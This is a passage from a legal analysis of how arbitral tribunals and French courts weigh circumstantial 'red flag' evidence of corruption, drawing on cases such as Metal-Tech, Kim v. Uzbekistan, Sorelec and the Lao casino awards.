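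Egypt argued in its defence that the company had obtained the supply contract through corruption. Its main evidence concerned Yehia El Komy, the company's local partner, who stood to earn an enormous amount from the $1.4 billion project. He had no experience of liquefied gas and had apparently made no net investment of his own. The first duty the company gave him was to secure the supply contract. Egypt also alleged corruption in the award of the construction contract to Halliburton, the American engineering company, but none of the three arbitrators accepted that allegation.

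The majority rejected the rest as well, holding that "even the reddest of red flags does not suffice without proof of corruption". They accepted that a circumstantial case often depends on connecting separate facts, but said there must first be facts to connect. In their view Egypt had produced too few, and neutral facts, which they called "black flags", outnumbered the red flags. They found that El Komy's company had studied possible sites, brought in a proposal from contractors, negotiated with the port authority and obtained licences. They also thought it relevant that Egypt had not prosecuted anyone over the alleged corruption. They noted in the award, which italaw publishes, that a tribunal in Cairo had rejected a corruption plea against the same company in a related case.

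The third arbitrator applied the same standard, the balance of probabilities, to the same evidence and would have dismissed the claims. In *Dissenting Opinion of Mark Clodfelter* (2018) he went through El Komy's supposed work item by item:

- A preliminary agreement promised his company's support for a feasibility study, but nobody produced any such work.
- Of a series of meetings with technical consultants about the site, he attended only the last.
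- Another consultant, already on the project, had made the first contact with the contractors.
- He had signed the port agreements, but nothing showed that he had negotiated them.
- The only evidence of his part in setting up the local company was that he once brought a photocopy of its registration papers to a meeting.

The company had also argued that El Komy thought of the project himself. The majority did not believe this, since the company's own evidence showed that the company had come up with the project and that other consultants had brought him in later. It concluded instead that he was a lobbyist who used his influence with senior officials without corruption. Clodfelter objected that there was no evidence of this honest influence and that the company itself had denied that El Komy influenced officials at all. Clodfelter saw no alternative to inferring that the true explanation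 was not innocent.

Clodfelter was right that the majority defended the company with an explanation the company itself had disowned. But his own conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a company may give a false explanation to hide something embarrassing but lawful, such as having paid a man far too much for his contacts. Under the standard he applied, however, he only needed to think bribery more likely than all the innocent explanations combined.

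The majority's phrase is better known than their reasoning, and it can mislead. If proven facts can serve as circumstantial evidence, a red flag that the tribunal has confirmed may be part of the proof, so it makes little sense to demand separate "proof". The passage about dots supports a more sensible reading, that these particular signs were too few and too weak. If the majority had agreed with Clodfelter about how little El Komy did, they might well have decided the other way under the same rules.

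### A president's daughter and two cement plants

In Kim v. Uzbekistan, twelve of the thirteen partners in Visor, a private equity group based in Kazakhstan, sued over their interest in two Uzbek cement plants. Uzbekistan alleged that they had made an "excess payment" to Gulnara Karimova, the daughter of its president at the time. It argued that the payment broke its criminal code and was contrary to international public policy. It also alleged corruption in a payment to Mr Bizakov. The ICSID tribunal rejected these and all its other objections in the *Decision on Jurisdiction* (2017), so the case could go on to the merits.

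Money going to a president's daughter is a striking red flag, and the tribunal followed it up. According to the ICC Commission on Arbitration and ADR, the arbitrators granted Uzbekistan's extensive extra request for documents about the finances of the share purchase. The documents' relevance was not yet apparent, but the arbitrators undertook to check it themselves. The red flags therefore led to a search that an ordinary allegation might not have justified. Even so, the tribunal did not find fraudulent conduct established, according to *International Public Policy, Corruption and Investor to State Arbitration* (Kago, Milej and colleagues, 2020).

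An allegation of excess payment is hard to prove because it has several parts. A high price for shares is suspicious only if the shares were worth less, and buyers often pay extra for control of a company. The state must also connect any excess to an official, and a president's relative does not automatically hold public office. Finally, it must identify what the official did, or was supposed to do, in return. The family connection is relevant to the link with an official, but it doesn't help establish what the cement plant was worth.

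In Exem Energy v. Sonangol (2021), a commercial arbitration in the Netherlands, the tribunal did find that corruption had tainted a share purchase, because the daughter of Angola's president had been involved in it. She had also chaired the state oil company that made the agreement. The arbitrators applied Dutch public policy and, according to the ICC Commission, did not use red flags. They did not need to show that the agreement broke a particular provision of criminal law. When a relative is on both sides of a transaction, the relationship can itself be the objection, whereas in Kim it only suggested a bribe that the state still had to prove.

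### Caution before a deal and proof after it

A sign that helps a company to choose its agents may prove little about any one of them. Suppose a company is considering 1,000 possible agents, of whom 50 would pass on bribes. Of those 50, 45 have close ties to an official, and so do 190 of the 950 honest agents. If the company turns away everyone with such ties, it avoids nine-tenths of the dishonest agents and can replace the honest ones it loses. The precaution works well. But fewer than one in five of the agents it turned away was dishonest, and a tribunal that treated the ties as proof would be wrong about the rest. (The figures are invented, and agents who end up in arbitration are not a random sample.)

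Companies also work with weaker information than tribunals do. Before a deal, they often rely on press reports and references that nobody has time to check, and their lawyers may have to say only whether the company has investigated the agent thoroughly enough to satisfy the enforcement authorities. A tribunal needs better evidence than gossip, and it has no reason to consider the company's appetite for risk.

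Hindsight also helps a tribunal, which may be able to find out whether the agent did any work, who won the contract and where the fee went, none of which anybody could know when the company hired him. Facts that justified only caution at the time may therefore become part of a convincing case later. But the ICC Commission warns against treating later events as proof of what the company knew. A bribery conviction five years after the company hired the agent may be good evidence about him, but it does not show that the company knew what he was like.

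Compliance software raises a similar difficulty. Some companies use machine learning to search for payments of unusual size or frequency. The software's designer must choose between missing more bribes and raising more false alarms. A company that plans to review every alert can tolerate many false ones. If a party later presents the alerts to a tribunal as evidence, the arbitrators need to know how the designer made that choice, and the Commission doubts that arbitrators or lawyers yet have the skills to judge it.

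### The ICC Commission's three steps

The ICC Commission released its guidance on red flags in November 2024, as part of a longer report that its task force on corruption is preparing. The report will include separate annexes on subjects such as the burden and standard of proof. It had apparently not appeared by the autumn of 2026, since the page for ICC's *Commission on Arbitration and ADR* still listed the task force and mentioned no final report. So arbitrators have the Commission's advice on how to examine red flags, but not its conclusions on how convinced they must be to find corruption.

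The Commission objects to calling a red flag circumstantial evidence from the outset. In its view, examining the red flag may give a tribunal circumstantial evidence. It recognises that some arbitrators would rather trust their instincts, and that others fear a formal method would make corruption harder to find. It answers that corruption deserves the same careful analysis as any other disputed issue, and that a method should make findings sounder, whether or not the tribunal finds corruption.

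**Identifying the red flag.** Arbitrators start by defining the alleged wrong. The United Nations Convention against Corruption covers more than a dozen corrupt practices, and what counts as a red flag depends on which one a party alleges. Bribery through an agent requires an undue advantage for an official in return for official action. Trading in influence, which means selling access to an official or influence over one, can be illegal in one country and lawful in another. An agent's friendship with a minister is a red flag only if it bears on one of the legal elements, which are the separate things a party must prove to establish the wrong.

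The Commission divides red flags into general and specific ones. General red flags concern the setting, such as a country, government or industry with a reputation for corruption. Specific red flags concern the people or the transaction. Besides the familiar signs about fees and connections, examples include an agent whom the deciding official recommended, a company that conceals its owners, tender conditions that seem to suit one bidder, and an asset that the buyer soon resells for far more than it paid.

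The second step is to validate each red flag by finding out whether it is true and how much it matters. The accuser may have confused two people with the same name, relied on a rumour, or misunderstood an ordinary business practice. Transparency International's index ranks countries by perceived corruption, and the ranking cited may come from the wrong period. For example, people saw the risk in Indonesia as higher and more centralised under President Suharto than in later years. General red flags can also overlap. Oil companies seem risky partly because of the countries where the oil is, so a tribunal that counts both the industry and the country may be counting one fact twice.

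How much a red flag suggests depends on the circumstances. An agent's lack of experience matters more if the job is technical. In a case involving the telecommunications company Alcatel, enforcement authorities noted that one of its agents dealt in perfume and had no background in telecommunications. Whether a fee is excessive depends on what similar companies paid for similar work at the time, and for an unusual transaction there may be nothing to compare it with. A fee payable only on success is normal in some industries, but it is more worrying when success depends on an official's discretion, because the agent then has a strong incentive to bribe the official.

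The tribunal should also examine the state's own conduct. If the state has known of an allegation for years and never investigated it, the tribunal may doubt that the state takes it seriously. If prosecutors have acted, a company may have agreed to a statement of facts in a settlement. The Commission would generally let arbitrators rely on those facts against that company, but it would treat them as further red flags in need of validation when they are used against someone who had no part in the settlement.

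Arbitrators must also look for contrary facts, which lawyers call green flags. Examples are a background check on the agent, anti-corruption terms in his contract, regular audits, and an official inquiry that found nothing. As with red flags, those closest to the transaction count most. A company's general policy against bribery is weak evidence if nobody enforced it, and even a careful check does not rule out a bribe. Lawyers call weak signs of risk pink flags.

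After confirming the individual facts, the arbitrators decide what those facts prove together. The Commission borrows a test from French case law, which requires the signs to be serious, precise and concordant. It takes "serious" to mean that a sign bears directly on an element of the wrong, and "precise" to mean that somebody has shown the sign's relevance to this particular deal. A percentage fee is precise if it was abnormal for that industry and nobody can give a legitimate reason for it. It isn't enough that percentage fees are becoming less common. Signs are "concordant" if they support the same conclusion.

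Under this approach, no number of general signs is enough. Arbitrators should not simply count specific signs either, because an honest transaction may show several and a well-concealed bribe may show none. Events close together in time may be connected, but their timing does not prove it. The Commission also rejects presuming corruption from a set of red flags, because most of these transactions look legitimate. It disagrees with the 2022 proposal on this point, although both would allow a finding without evidence of the payment itself.

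A tribunal may have strong evidence for some elements of alleged corruption and little for others. In Lao Holdings v. Laos (2019), a casino dispute in which one red flag was an order to stop an audit, the tribunal did not require clear and convincing evidence of every element. It held that any such evidence had to point clearly to corruption, and that the remaining elements could be reasonably inferred. The allegation as a whole still had to be proved to a standard above the balance of probabilities.

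The Commission's account of how much a confirmed red flag proves is less convincing. It holds that confirming a red flag makes an element of the wrong probable, unless other facts contradict it, but that the red flag has "yet to acquire probative force". In ordinary language, a fact that makes something more probable is already some evidence of it. The distinction is more useful as advice to hear the other side before reaching a conclusion. The Commission also says that successful circumstantial reasoning makes a finding of corruption "inevitable", even though it assumes that a civil standard applies. An arbitrator who took "inevitable" literally would require far more than a balance of probabilities.

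### The steps applied to an invented case

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company wins a 25-year, $200 million concession in 2011 to run a container port. In 2018 a new government cancels the concession, the company brings a claim, and the state replies that the company bribed the former transport minister through a consultant.

The tribunal first defines the wrong as bribery through an intermediary. The state therefore has to show that the consultant's fee included an advantage for the minister and that this advantage was meant to influence his decision. Since the state also says that the company obtained the concession through the bribe, it has to show that the bribe affected the result. The state relies on six red flags and the company offers two green ones, and the tribunal then checks all eight.

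| Sign | What the tribunal finds | Value after checking |
|---|---|---|
| The country ranks badly for corruption | The ranking dates from 2018; in 2011 the country was near the middle | None |
| Ports are a risky industry | True, but equally true of every bidder | Very low |
| The company hired the consultant five weeks before the award | Emails show that he had started work seven months earlier | Low |
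| The company paid him $8 million for winning | The fee was 4% of the value; the company paid at most 1.5% on similar projects | High |
| He was a friend of the minister | They owned a haulage firm together until shortly before the tender | High |
| The money went to a foreign bank | He lives in that country and declared the income there | Neutral |
| The company ran a background check (green) | The check missed the haulage firm, which was in a public register | Low |
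| The consultant wrote a traffic study (green) | The study is genuine, and an expert values it at $300,000 | Moderate |

Several red flags have lost most of their value as evidence, but the friendship is more serious than the state alleged. The study shows that the consultant was not a complete sham and gives the tribunal a rough price for his work, which leaves about $7.7 million unexplained. The company's witness says that the consultant "opened doors" but cannot say which ones.

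In the third step, the tribunal looks at how the minister decided. An evaluation committee had ranked the company's bid third, and the minister overruled it within a week without giving reasons. The unexplained money could have funded a bribe, the shared business is a plausible route for getting it to the minister, and the fee depended on a decision that he then made against the committee's advice. These facts bear on different elements of bribery and support the same account. A tribunal could reasonably find bribery on the balance of probabilities, even though nobody has traced any money to the minister. A tribunal that requires clear and convincing evidence might still not find it.

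If the committee, made up of outside experts, had instead ranked the company first by a wide margin and the minister had signed what it recommended, the consultant's fee and his link with the minister would be just as suspicious, and he might still have passed on part of the money. But the state could no longer show that a bribe won the concession, because the company would probably have won without one. If the consultant were suing for an unpaid part of his fee, the tribunal would have to decide a different question, whether his contract existed to channel money to the minister. It could find that the contract did and award him nothing, while another tribunal, with the same documents, upheld the company's right to the port.

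## What tribunals may infer from missing explanations

In the invented port case, the company's witness could not say what most of the consultant's $8 million had paid for. Honest companies usually know what they bought, so the missing answer counts against the company. How much it counts depends on why the answer is missing and on whether the tribunal is drawing an adverse inference, demanding an explanation, or reversing the burden of proof. Lawyers often confuse these devices because a party can lose under any of them by failing to give an explanation.

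### Adverse inferences, demands for an explanation and reversed burdens

Suppose the tribunal orders the port company to hand over the consultant's monthly reports, and the company refuses without giving a reason. The tribunal may draw an adverse inference that the reports would have harmed the company's case or never existed. It must still decide whether this inference and the other evidence together prove a bribe.

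A tribunal can demand an explanation even if nobody has refused anything. Once the state has proved the size of the fee and the consultant's business with the minister, the tribunal may ask the company what the fee was for. The burden of proof stays with the state throughout, but if the company has no answer, the state's unopposed evidence may be enough to meet it.

Under a true reversal of the burden of proof, the company would have to prove that it did not bribe the minister, and it would lose if the tribunal ended up undecided. The World Bank has a rule of this kind for its contractors. *The Evidence of Corruption in Investment Arbitration* (Caprasse and Tecqmenne, 2022) studied forty awards and concluded that apparently no investment tribunal had ever agreed to shift the burden. In Metal-Tech, the company could not document its consultants' services, but Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Proving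 Corruption in Arbitration* treats the case as a demand for an explanation rather than a shift of the burden.

The ICC Commission on Arbitration and ADR, whose guidance also covers commercial cases, uses the terms more loosely. It accepts that a tribunal may shift the burden on a particular issue when a strange fact concerns something a party ought to know about, such as a highly paid consultant who left no trace of any work. A company can show that its files contain a traffic study by producing it, but a state has no way to prove that the study isn't there. The Commission thinks it matters little whether lawyers call this shifting or reversing the burden, as long as the tribunal gets the evidence.

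That is fair if the only issue is whether the consultant worked. But a company's failure to prove that he did does not establish corruption. A consultant who did nothing may have been passing money to a minister, or he may have been paid because he was the finance director's brother-in-law. If the tribunal treats missing proof of work as proof of corruption, then whatever it calls the step, it has shifted the burden of proof for the whole accusation onto the company.

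*Summary of Young-OGEMID Symposium No. 19* (Shin, 2025) records an online discussion in which Martim Della Valle, a Brazilian lawyer and arbitrator, proposed that one red flag should be enough to start a closer review. If the tribunal found the red flags strong and numerous enough, it would tell the accused party to disprove the allegation. If that party failed, the tribunal would decide on the balance of probabilities. He thought two uncontested red flags could be enough to infer corruption.

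Della Valle's own list of twenty common red flags includes some that an honest company could show: a country with a history of corruption, a state-owned customer, and a risky industry such as mining. An honest mining company with a state-owned customer in such a country would show all three before anyone looked at its consultants, and it could not contest them because they would be true. Della Valle does say that tribunals must judge red flags against normal practice in the industry, which would remove some of these false alarms. Even so, the proposal would be safer if only red flags about the particular transaction could trigger it.

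### The rules on producing evidence

Article 43 of the ICSID Convention, the treaty that established the centre, gives ICSID tribunals their main power to ask for evidence. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a tribunal may at any stage call on them to produce documents or other evidence, and it may visit the scene of the dispute and make inquiries there. It can do either without a request from the parties. But the article lets a tribunal call only on the parties for evidence, and it sets no penalty for refusing.

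Rule 34(3) of ICSID's 2006 Arbitration Rules required the parties to cooperate in producing evidence. If a party did not, the tribunal had to take formal note of the failure and of any reasons given. ICSID's *Production of Documents*, its guidance on those rules, says that the tribunal may also draw adverse inferences or order the uncooperative party to pay costs.

ICSID's new arbitration rules took effect on 1 July 2022 (Morris and Winter-Barker, 2022, *Key Arbitration Considerations After ICSID Rule Update*). Rule 36 contains the general principles of evidence, and Rule 37 covers disputes over requests for documents (ICSID, 2023). Kathrin Betz, a Swiss criminal lawyer who took part in the symposium, noted that the new rules neither mention nor prohibit adverse inferences, and concluded that tribunals may still draw them. The old rules can still apply because, under Article 44 of the ICSID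 Convention, which Britain's *Arbitration (International Investment Disputes) Act 1966* reproduces, a case follows the rules in force when the parties consented to arbitration, unless they agree otherwise.

The International Bar Association (IBA) rules on evidence, designed for use alongside the rules of institutions such as ICSID, give more detail. Under Article 9(6) of the 2020 edition (Article 9(5) in the 2010 edition), a tribunal may infer that a document would be adverse to a party's interests if that party fails, without a satisfactory explanation, to produce it after the tribunal ordered it, or after the other side requested it and the party did not object in time. Article 9(7) allows a similar inference from a failure to provide other evidence, including testimony.

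This permission covers only inferences about what the missing document contains. If a company withholds a consultant's bank statements, the tribunal may infer that they would show something damaging. It needs other evidence to conclude that they would show a payment to the minister rather than, for example, income the consultant hid from the tax office.

### When silence is informative

Europe Cement v. Turkey (2009), a fraud case, is a good example of a tribunal reasonably counting a party's silence against it. The company said it owned shares in Turkey and relied on copies of the certificates. According to the passage the ICC Commission on Arbitration and ADR quotes, it could have produced the certificates but never did. The tribunal took this as support for an inference that the company had never possessed the originals, or that they would not survive forensic analysis, in which case its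 claim to the shares was fraudulent. A shareholder would normally have such certificates and every reason to show them.

The Basel Institute on Governance has helped turn this common sense into a set of conditions, which Shin reproduces. The party that wants the inference must present compelling signs of corruption and all the supporting evidence it has, unless the tribunal has found sufficient signs on its own. The other party must have access to the missing evidence and no convincing reason for withholding it. The inference must be reasonable, fit the known facts and relate logically to what the missing evidence would probably have contained.

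These conditions largely assume that the evidence exists, which is often the point in dispute. An engineer who designed a quay will have drawings, but a lobbyist who spent a month talking to officials may have only a diary and some restaurant bills, so missing reports prove less against him. The tribunal therefore has to ask what records genuine work of this kind would have left. An order naming the documents also helps, because the party then has to say whether it lost them, never had them or does not want to show them.

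How strongly missing reports suggest bribery depends on why they are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 out of 100 honest companies could produce their consultants' reports, but only 20 out of 100 companies that bribed through consultants could. Reports would be missing at 5 of the honest companies and 80 of the dishonest ones, a sixteenfold difference. If a flood had destroyed nine-tenths of everyone's files, about 90 of the honest companies and 98 of the dishonest ones would have no reports, so their absence would hardly help to tell the two groups apart.

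Sometimes neither party can produce the key document. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *2025 PAW* (2025), a report on a panel in Paris, repeats a story told by Vladimir Khvalei, a former vice-president of the ICC's arbitration court. A consultant claimed $2 million for "technical technological documentation", and the customer admitted having received it but would not pay. When the arbitrator asked to see a copy, neither of them had one. Under the IBA rules a tribunal "may" draw an adverse inference from missing evidence but does not have to, so the blog goes too far when it concludes that tribunals must essentially assume the worst if a party has exclusive access to crucial evidence and fails to present it. In a case like this the tribunal may not need to infer bribery, because it can refuse the fee if the consultant has not shown any work.

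### Lost records, secrets and seized files

Probably the most common innocent reason for a gap is that the company lawfully destroyed its old files before the arbitration began, which may be ten years after it hired the consultant. Forensic Risk Alliance's *Corruption Evidence in Arbitration* (2024), an article by forensic accountants, accepts that data can be justifiably missing because the law no longer required the company to keep it or because the records were never complete. The article recommends that experts disclose what they could not obtain and why. A tribunal can check such an explanation by looking at what else is missing, since a company that lost all its files from 2009 has a better excuse than one that lost only the consultant's.

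Claims of confidentiality are harder to assess, because honest and dishonest parties may give the same reason. Police seldom want to share details of an open investigation because doing so could warn suspects or expose informants, and a company may have promised secrecy to its bank or customers. An AI developer that refused to let inspectors into a data centre could also cite secrecy. But a party can often show the arbitrators what it must keep from the public. ICSID published the main corruption decision in the Niko cases, two linked disputes in Bangladesh, with the confidential passages removed. A party's refusal to show a document becomes more suspicious if it rejects every way of keeping the document confidential.

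The most serious difficulty arises when the state alleging bribery has also seized the investor's files. Shin records a question about this situation, in which witnesses might also be afraid to testify against their own country's officials. Della Valle answered that the state must then produce the documents it holds, or there would be a serious due process issue. Betz added that if a state relies on its criminal file, the investor must have access to it too. Otherwise prosecutors could select the pages that look bad and leave the investor to explain them from memory.

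Della Valle also thought that honest companies can usually dispel suspicion in other ways, such as by showing that the consultant was paid by the hour at market rates, that the money went to a legitimate account in his own name, or that he regularly did such work for others. This helps a company that hired an engineer more than one that hired a well-connected lobbyist for a success fee, which may be unattractive without being a bribe.

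A witness's silence is weaker evidence against the company than a missing document, since the witness may be protecting himself. Betz warned that testimony from a confidential arbitration may end up in a prosecutor's file, and that officials who took bribes may prefer not to testify. She suggested letting witnesses refuse to incriminate themselves. Under such a rule, if a tribunal drew a conclusion against the company from a consultant's refusal, it would hold the company responsible for a choice the company did not control.

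States can be silent too, for example by not investigating a deal until the investor sues. In the symposium, Della Valle treated such inaction as relevant but would not give it too much weight, because a time limit may have barred prosecution and some prosecutors take orders from the government. A tribunal can ask the state when it first heard of the allegation and what it did next. If the state will not answer, the tribunal can also draw an adverse inference against it.

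### The French courts in Belokon and Sorelec

National courts face a related problem when a losing state asks them to annul an award because of corruption. French courts look for signs that are serious, precise and concordant, the same test the ICC Commission recommends to arbitrators. The judges do not need a record of the bribe. Unlike arbitrators, they must decide whether giving effect to the award would violate France's idea of international public policy, a small set of principles that it upholds even in cross-border cases.

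In Belokon v. Kyrgyzstan (2017), the Paris Court of Appeal applied this idea to money laundering and annulled an award that Valeri Belokon had won against Kyrgyzstan. According to the judgment, which the ICC Commission on Arbitration and ADR quotes, enforcing the award would have let him benefit from the proceeds of criminal activity. The court considered this a manifest, effective and concrete violation of international public policy. Forensic Risk Alliance reports that the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, took the same position on review in March 2022.

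Sorelec v. Libya (2020) concerned bribery. Sorelec, a French construction company, had obtained an ICC award of $452 million on the basis of a settlement with Libya. The Paris Court of Appeal found that the settlement was fraudulent and annulled the award, and the Court of Cassation upheld the annulment in September 2022. Forensic Risk Alliance lists the four signs on which the appeal judges relied:

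- Libya was in chaos when the parties settled, which made corruption easier.
- The settlement lacked some of the administrative authorisations it should have had.
- The parties concluded it in haste.
- Sorelec made no concessions in return, so the terms were contrary to Libya's interests.

The court concluded from these signs that the minister in charge of the settlement had received a bribe. Two of the signs are absences, and one of them may be weak evidence. A country in chaos may rush a settlement and skip its paperwork without any bribe, so the first sign partly explains the second and third. The one-sided terms are harder to explain without bribery, because officials who settle a claim normally want something in exchange. But a frightened or incompetent minister might still have signed. The case for bribery depends heavily on how bad the terms were.

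The forensic accountants say the French test reverses the burden of proof, so that sufficiently serious, precise and consistent signs create a presumption of guilt that the other party must rebut. The ICC Commission uses the test as a guide to reasoning from circumstantial evidence and generally leaves the burden on the party that alleges corruption. The difference is small if the signs have already persuaded the judges, since the other party then has to answer them anyway. But if a court let weaker signs create the presumption, a company without records could lose even though the judges were undecided.

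Libya had not pleaded corruption in the arbitration. The Paris court held that even a party that knowingly kept silent about corruption during the arbitration could raise it afterwards, because international public policy was at stake. The rule protects the public when its officials may have had their own reasons for staying silent. It also lets a state fight the case on other grounds and raise corruption only if it loses. French judges may order the parties to provide more evidence, as the Paris court did in the Alstom litigation, a dispute over consultants' fees.

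### Arbitrators who raise corruption themselves

Sorelec gives arbitrators a practical reason to look into suspicions that neither side has raised, since a court may otherwise annul their award years later. This reason does not apply at ICSID, because public policy is not a ground for annulment under the Convention. But Caprasse and Tecqmenne argue that ICSID arbitrators should use their own powers of inquiry precisely because nobody will be able to correct the omission afterwards if they ignore corruption.

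The traditional objection is that arbitrators decide the dispute the parties bring them and are not police. In ICC Case No. 6497, the tribunal said it had no duty to search for the truth independently and should reject an unconvincing allegation of bribery even if it had doubts. The tribunal in ICC Case No. 7047 thought it need not investigate if the defendant never used the word "bribery". This approach makes sense when each side is likely to expose the other's misconduct, but it works badly for bribery, because the investor will not mention a bribe it paid and the state may be protecting the official who took it.

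Arbitrators have become more willing to raise corruption, but they do not always investigate it. In Infinito Gold v. Costa Rica, a court had annulled a gold-mining concession on environmental grounds, and President Óscar Arias later revived it. The state alleged that he had received a donation from the investor's shareholder, but withdrew the allegation after a criminal court ended the investigation because of a time limit. The tribunal still considered corruption, but it asked for no further evidence, found the existing evidence insufficient and declared that it had "discharged its ex officio duty", meaning its duty to act without a request. Caprasse and Tecqmenne object that the time limit had no bearing on whether the president was guilty. They are right, though the tribunal also found no evidence that he had received the donation.

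The Singapore International Commercial Court went further in a case that followed the Lao Holdings arbitration. The parties had settled and agreed that neither could add evidence if the arbitration resumed. When it resumed, the tribunals admitted new evidence of corruption and dismissed the investors' claims. The court refused the investors' request to set the awards aside, holding that arbitrators have a "public duty" to deal with corruption and that no agreement between the parties can stop them from reviewing evidence of it.

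An inquiry into corruption can take years. In the Niko cases, a Canadian-owned gas company faced two state-owned companies in Bangladesh before two tribunals with the same three members. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 15* shows that the tribunals listed possible issues concerning the alleged corruption in the summer of 2016 and consulted the parties on the list. The state companies later wanted the tribunals to seek evidence from a Canadian investigation. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 18* records that in early 2017 the tribunals asked the companies what they had already requested from the Canadian police and what "precise steps" they now wanted. ICSID's *Decision on the Corruption Claim* (2019) came in February of that year, more than two and a half years after the inquiry began. According to Yueming Yan, another speaker at the symposium, the tribunals had already decided on corruption claims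 once and reopened the question for new evidence.

A tribunal may be unable to conduct such an inquiry without seeming to favour the state. In most investment cases, only the investor can lose its claim because of what the tribunal finds, and every question about a consultant helps the defence. A tribunal that looks for corruption without specific grounds may also exceed its mandate. Emmanuel Igbokwe, who wrote a book on arbitrators' duty to investigate bribery, told the symposium that arbitration needs people who will not "cower in fear" when a party threatens to challenge them as biased. He argued that a tribunal exceeds its mandate only by granting a party more than it claimed, so an inquiry does not exceed it. This answers the objection about mandate but not the one about bias. Igbokwe also admitted that he did not know who should pay if the inquiry finds nothing.

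The risk of bias is smallest when the tribunal asks about a particular fact already in evidence, such as a payment with no matching work, and greatest when it starts from the country's reputation. The Niko tribunals used a useful safeguard when they made the state companies, which wanted more evidence, explain what they had done to get it. Arbitrators can also ask the investor what its consultant did and the state what its police know, but they must let each side comment on the other's answers. A tribunal that notices a $4 million payment for no apparent work and asks nothing is favouring the investor, although the investor may feel that such questions help build the state's case.

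## Different judges on the same corruption evidence

Comparing decisions about the same payments can help show how much the standard of proof matters. If two tribunals reach different results, the cause may be the standard, how they weighed the red flags, or a document that only one of them had. Most investment disputes go before a single tribunal, so such comparisons are rare. Two groups of decisions come close, one about casinos in Laos and the other about a French company's consultants in China.

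### The casinos in Laos

In 2007 two American businessmen, John Baldwin and Shawn Scott, began setting up gambling businesses in Laos. According to IISD's *Laos prevails in defending its first known treaty-based ISDS cases* (2019), they worked through Sanum Investments, registered in Macau, and its Dutch parent, Lao Holdings. Their main asset was the Savan Vegas casino, near a bridge to Thailand. They got into disputes with their Lao partner, ST, and then with the government.

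In August 2012 both companies began arbitrations against Laos. Lao Holdings filed at ICSID under Laos's treaty with the Netherlands, and Sanum filed under Laos's treaty with China. Their complaints included an 80% tax on casino revenue and oppressive audits, and they eventually put their loss at between $690 million and $1 billion. Laos replied that the companies had paid bribes both to set up the business and while running it.

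The two tribunals gave their awards on the same day in August 2019, but they were not independent of each other. Aceris Law's *Proving Corruption in Investment Arbitration* (2019) lists Bernard Hanotiau and Brigitte Stern on both tribunals, with only the presidents differing. The tribunals also held joint hearings, and long passages of the two awards, which italaw publishes, are almost identical. The second award therefore does little to confirm the first. The cases are more useful for comparing standards of proof, because the same arbitrators judged the same evidence about several of the payments against two standards.

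Both sides accepted that Laos had the burden of proof. Laos wanted the tribunals to infer bribery from red flags unless the investors could explain them. The investors wanted clear and convincing evidence based on "substantial facts" rather than inferences. The tribunals required a higher standard of proof than the balance of probabilities, but were willing to infer some elements of an allegation.

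They also thought that a tribunal applying the balance of probabilities stands back and makes an overall assessment, while one applying the clear and convincing standard must test the "building blocks" more rigorously. On that view, the choice of standard also determines the method. But a tribunal can check every fact closely and then ask only whether bribery is more likely than not.

| Alleged payment | Clear and convincing evidence? | More likely than not? |
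|---|---|---|
| $30,000 to tax officials for a favourable tax agreement, 2009 | No | Neither tribunal said |
| $21,000 to an official to extend that agreement, 2011 | No | No in Sanum; the Lao Holdings tribunal did not say |
| $270,000 to officials to stop an audit, 2012 | No | Yes |
| Almost $200,000 through a consultant to get ST's slot-machine club closed, 2012 | No | Yes |
| $575,000 to keep a witness from testifying, 2014 | No | Yes |

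The tribunals thought several of Laos's other allegations, including an alleged $7 million offer to the prime minister, were too poorly supported to discuss. Three of the five allegations in the table met the lower standard of proof but not the higher one, so the choice of standard had a large effect on what the arbitrators were prepared to find.

### The backpack and the audit

The circumstantial evidence was strongest for the audit allegation. In July 2012 the accounting firm Ernst & Young was examining the casino's books. On 8 July Baldwin warned his finance chief of "an extraordinary expense of $500,000 this week". His assistant then flew to the capital, Vientiane, with $300,000 in a backpack and delivered it to Sengkeo Phimmasone, a consultant and the investors' main go-between with the government. She put $30,000 into a bank account in New York. At about the same time, unidentified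 officials ordered the auditors to stop work.

Baldwin said the money was a loan to a friend who needed to pay bills on a hotel she was building. Nobody had written the loan down, and by 2018 she had repaid only about $15,000. The tribunals did not believe him. He had a strong motive to stop the audit because he knew about irregularities in the books, which another firm, BDO, later uncovered. The investors suggested that officials had called off the auditors because the audit had found nothing, but the tribunals answered that in that case officials would have told them to keep looking. They inferred that Sengkeo had kept a tenth of the money and passed on the rest.

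The tribunals stated this as their conclusion and then held that the evidence for it was not clear and convincing. Their main reason was that Laos had not identified anyone who took the money. Ernst & Young must have known who told it to stop, so the government could have started with that person and worked its way up. The tribunals found it "disturbing" that Laos had not prosecuted any of the alleged recipients or shown that it had seriously investigated them.

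This criticism of Laos is fair, but the missing investigation is weak evidence about whether the bribe took place, because we might expect no investigation whether an official was guilty or the government was merely careless. If a senior official had taken the money, the government might well have avoided finding out who it was, and the tribunals suggested that Laos may have wanted to spare itself embarrassment. An inquiry that identified a recipient would have greatly strengthened Laos's case. The lack of one is a better reason to make the state bear the consequences of poor preparation than to doubt that the bribe took place.

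The tribunals also relied on the coincidence in timing without addressing a discrepancy in the dates. Laos dated the order to stop the audit to 12 July, but the auditors' letter gave 10 July. Questions to Baldwin at a hearing dated the flight with the backpack to 11 July, so the cash may have arrived after the order. That wouldn't rule out a bribe, since people can agree on one first and pay it later, and Baldwin's warning about the expense came before either date.

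### A confession that failed

Unlike the audit allegation, the allegation about extending the tax agreement had a witness who said he had delivered the bribe himself. Bouker Noutharath was a retired hospital worker from Washington State who had moved back to Laos. He had no experience as a consultant but had good contacts in the government. The casino hired him in March 2011 to lobby for the extension and paid him $21,000 that month. He later agreed to cooperate with the government and testified that he had handed the money to an official, but he could not remember the official's name.

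His bank records showed three withdrawals over about a week, totaling nearly $21,000 and including $9,000 to his son. The investors called him a disgruntled former employee. Both tribunals found too many gaps in his story. In the Sanum award, also on italaw, the arbitrators added that Laos had not proved this bribe even on the balance of probabilities. The Lao Holdings tribunal ruled only on the higher standard. The two awards do not conflict on this point, but someone who read only the Lao Holdings award could think the evidence was stronger than the Sanum tribunal found it to be.

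The arbitrators therefore found the direct evidence less persuasive than the circumstantial evidence. That was reasonable, because Noutharath might have been lying to please the government, and he left out the one detail anybody could have checked. By contrast, nobody disputed that the $300,000 had reached Sengkeo, and Baldwin had admitted most of the important facts about it himself.

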